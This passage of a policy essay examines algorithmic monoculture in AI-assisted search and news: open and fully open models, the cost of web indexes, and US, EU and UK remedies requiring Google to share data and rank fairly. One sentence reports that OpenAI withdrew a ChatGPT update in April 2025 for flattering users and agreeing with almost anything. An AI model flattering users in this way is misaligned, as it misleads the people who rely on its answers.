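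The same logic applies to two rival reporters searching a large archive for the one document that shows someone warned about the bridge. Each has time to open one file, and chance decides who goes first. Using their own judgement, each has a 50% chance of picking the right file, independently of the other. An AI assistant ranks the right file first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. If both reporters use the assistant, the one who goes second has to open the second file on its list.

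| Who uses the assistant | Each reporter's chance of finding the document | Chance that either finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.5% | 75% |
| One | 45% with the assistant, 35% without | 80% |
| Both | 36% | 72% |

Each reporter has a better chance with the assistant, whether the other doesn't use it (45% against 37.5%) or does (36% against 35%). So both use it, and each ends up with a lower chance than if neither had. The public is also less likely to see the document than if neither had used it, and most likely to see it when only one does.

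I invented these numbers to fall in a fairly narrow range. If the assistant ranked the right file first 70% of the time, sharing it would beat two separate judgements. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a range always exists under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, but they did not show that real systems fall inside it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a different hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument is a good reason to keep some people searching by other routes, but a poor reason to reject an assistant that is much better than the alternatives.

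### Who makes the alternatives

Parikh's 105 models give a rough picture of the supply. Of these, 53 came from leading American companies and 27 from Chinese ones. For a reader worried only about government pressure, those 80 models would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. This is a count of models, and users are concentrated on far fewer of them.

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can no longer change that copy. American developers of such models include Meta, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Mistral is French, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A public library could run several of these models and no maker could switch them off, but it would still depend on the makers for newer versions.

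Fully open models go further, because the developer also publishes the training data or the means to rebuild it. The two best-known projects have public or charitable backing:

- OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million between them, so it depends partly on one government and one chipmaker.
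- Apertus comes from two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025. Its developers leave out sites that have opted out of AI crawling, even if the opt-out came after the crawl.

Apertus's policy is fair to publishers, but it also raises the share of state media in the remaining training text. Licences for news archives would fix this, and a public project could request terms that a commercial rival could not, such as access only for research and libraries.

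### The price of a web index

An AI model needs a search index to find a news story that wasn't in its training data. Few companies keep a large, current index of their own. Many smaller search engines have bought results from Google or Microsoft, and in August 2025 Microsoft closed the service that sold Bing results to software developers. If two assistants rent the same index, a reader who switches between them is still getting answers drawn from the same collection of pages.

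Storing the text is fairly cheap, but keeping it fresh, ranking it and answering millions of people at once is expensive. Revisiting 10 billion pages every week means fetching about 16,500 pages every second. According to the 2024 ruling in the US case against Google, Apple estimated that running its own general search engine would cost about $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on search. That estimate covers a complete rival to Google, not just an index.

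Public projects have far less money. The Open Web Index, a European research project, began in 2022 with €8.5 million from the EU and has opened an early version to outside users. Common Crawl offers its copies of the web for free, but it collects them in large batches, which is too slow for news. Users also have to rank the pages themselves.

Either project can be useful without matching Google. An index of one country's local newspapers, court records, council minutes and public archives would cover a small fraction of the web, but it would include the pages that a general index is most likely to rank low. If libraries in several countries built such indexes and let any assistant search them, even a small AI company's assistant could find the inspection file.

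### Forcing Google to share

Courts and regulators have tried to make it cheaper for Google's rivals to compete. In the American case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He declined to ban Google from paying for default placement, but ordered it to share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors. Both sides have appealed the final judgment, issued in December 2025, and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google argues that it won by competing on the merits (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). It also says the government's proposals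 for enforcing the order go beyond what the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

In July 2026 the EU issued binding rules under its Digital Markets Act that require Google to share anonymised search data with eligible rivals, including chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). By late September Google had appealed, arguing that the rules would expose people's private searches without enough anonymisation (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

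Google has an interest in this argument, but the problem is real. Someone who searches for a named engineer and a particular bridge may be the only person to do so that year. Removing rare searches protects that person, but a small search engine needs those searches most, since it can learn about common ones from its own users. Data that is safe to share will probably help rivals more with common searches, such as those about the weather, than with rare ones.

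A rival engine also needs its own index, because search data only records which pages people chose from Google's list. An engine that trained heavily on that data might copy Google's ranking and its mistakes. For the same reason, the index data in the American order may do less for independence than it seems.

### Britain's rules on AI summaries

Britain has done the most to regulate AI search summaries. In October 2025 its competition regulator, the CMA, gave Google a special legal status that lets the CMA set rules for Google's search service (CMA, 2026). The first rule came into force on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers control the use of their search content in generative AI, give them figures on how people engage with it there, and attribute it clearly. Publishers can now keep their articles out of AI Overviews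 without losing their place in the ordinary results, and Google plans to offer the same controls worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026).

The opt-out gives a publisher something to bargain with, but a small newspaper may gain little by using it. If it withdraws its bridge story but the nine outlets that rewrote it don't withdraw theirs, Google can still summarise the rewrites. Large publishers, or many small ones acting together, have more bargaining power. The regulator, the CMA, has put off the question of payment. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), it planned to wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content.

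The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) is a second rule, from 17 June. It requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including inside AI features, and to give notice of important changes. The notices provide some of what a log of policy changes would, but they go to publishers, and the rule does not require a tamper-evident record.

The CMA also wants Android and Chrome to prompt users every year to choose a search service, with AI assistants that meet its criteria among the options. The proposed screen has 12 places. In Chrome on desktop computers and iPhones, users could not skip it and would have to try their choice for at least a week, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*. Any service on the screen would have to attribute publishers' content fairly. According to Wraight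 (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, the CMA was still analysing responses in early November and expected to decide by the end of the year.

It could improve the screen by showing which index each service uses. If six of the 12 services searched one index, five searched another and one had its own, the 12 would provide as much diversity as 2.3 equally used indexes.

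### Would people use the choice?

State enforcers in the American case doubt that people choose freely while Google can pay to be the default on their phones. They argue that without a ban on such payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Experience in Europe supports them, since Google has shown Android users there a choice of search engines for years and still handles the great majority of searches. Britain's yearly prompt and trial week may do better, but most people will probably not switch. Rules on attribution and ranking therefore matter more than the choice screen, because they also protect people who never switch.

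People who switch may look for an assistant that agrees with them, and the Swiss ballot results suggest they could find one. Newspapers have always had partisan readers too, but few people think having only one newspaper would solve that. A single dominant AI company would also be tempted to please its users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Users who noticed had other assistants to compare it with.

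An open model keeps the political slant of its training even when someone else runs it, but outsiders can retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Such retraining corrects only the subjects that someone thought to test, and the people doing it have political views of their own. With a fully open model, whose training text is public, researchers can also search that text for the source of a bias. Using models from two countries helps when each answers more freely about the other's government than about its own, but that may not be the case, since an OECD summary describes American models as reluctant to criticise Xi.

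The objection about accuracy is harder to answer. Smaller providers often have weaker models, and some of what looks like independence is error. In Parikh's test, the most unusual model was Microsoft's small Phi-4, and some of its answers were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. Someone who switches from the best assistant to a worse one purely for variety will be wrong more often.

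Instead of choosing one assistant, a reader could use a tool that puts each question to several and shows their answers side by side, with the disagreements marked. The tool shouldn't take a vote, since on Colombian law a vote did worse than the best model. In the example of the three linked assistants, they would disagree on 24% of questions, and the reader could check only those. The tool would cost more to run than a single assistant, and it would miss the 7.2% of questions where all three are wrong together.

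In those cases, the reader needs a document. A sources-first tool would show the links, dates and a short passage from each page before any summary, because few people will click on links under a finished answer. It would also group pages that copy one another, so that nine rewrites of the bridge story appeared as one report. The tool should search more than one index, because a page that no index contains can't appear in any answer, however many assistants the reader asks.
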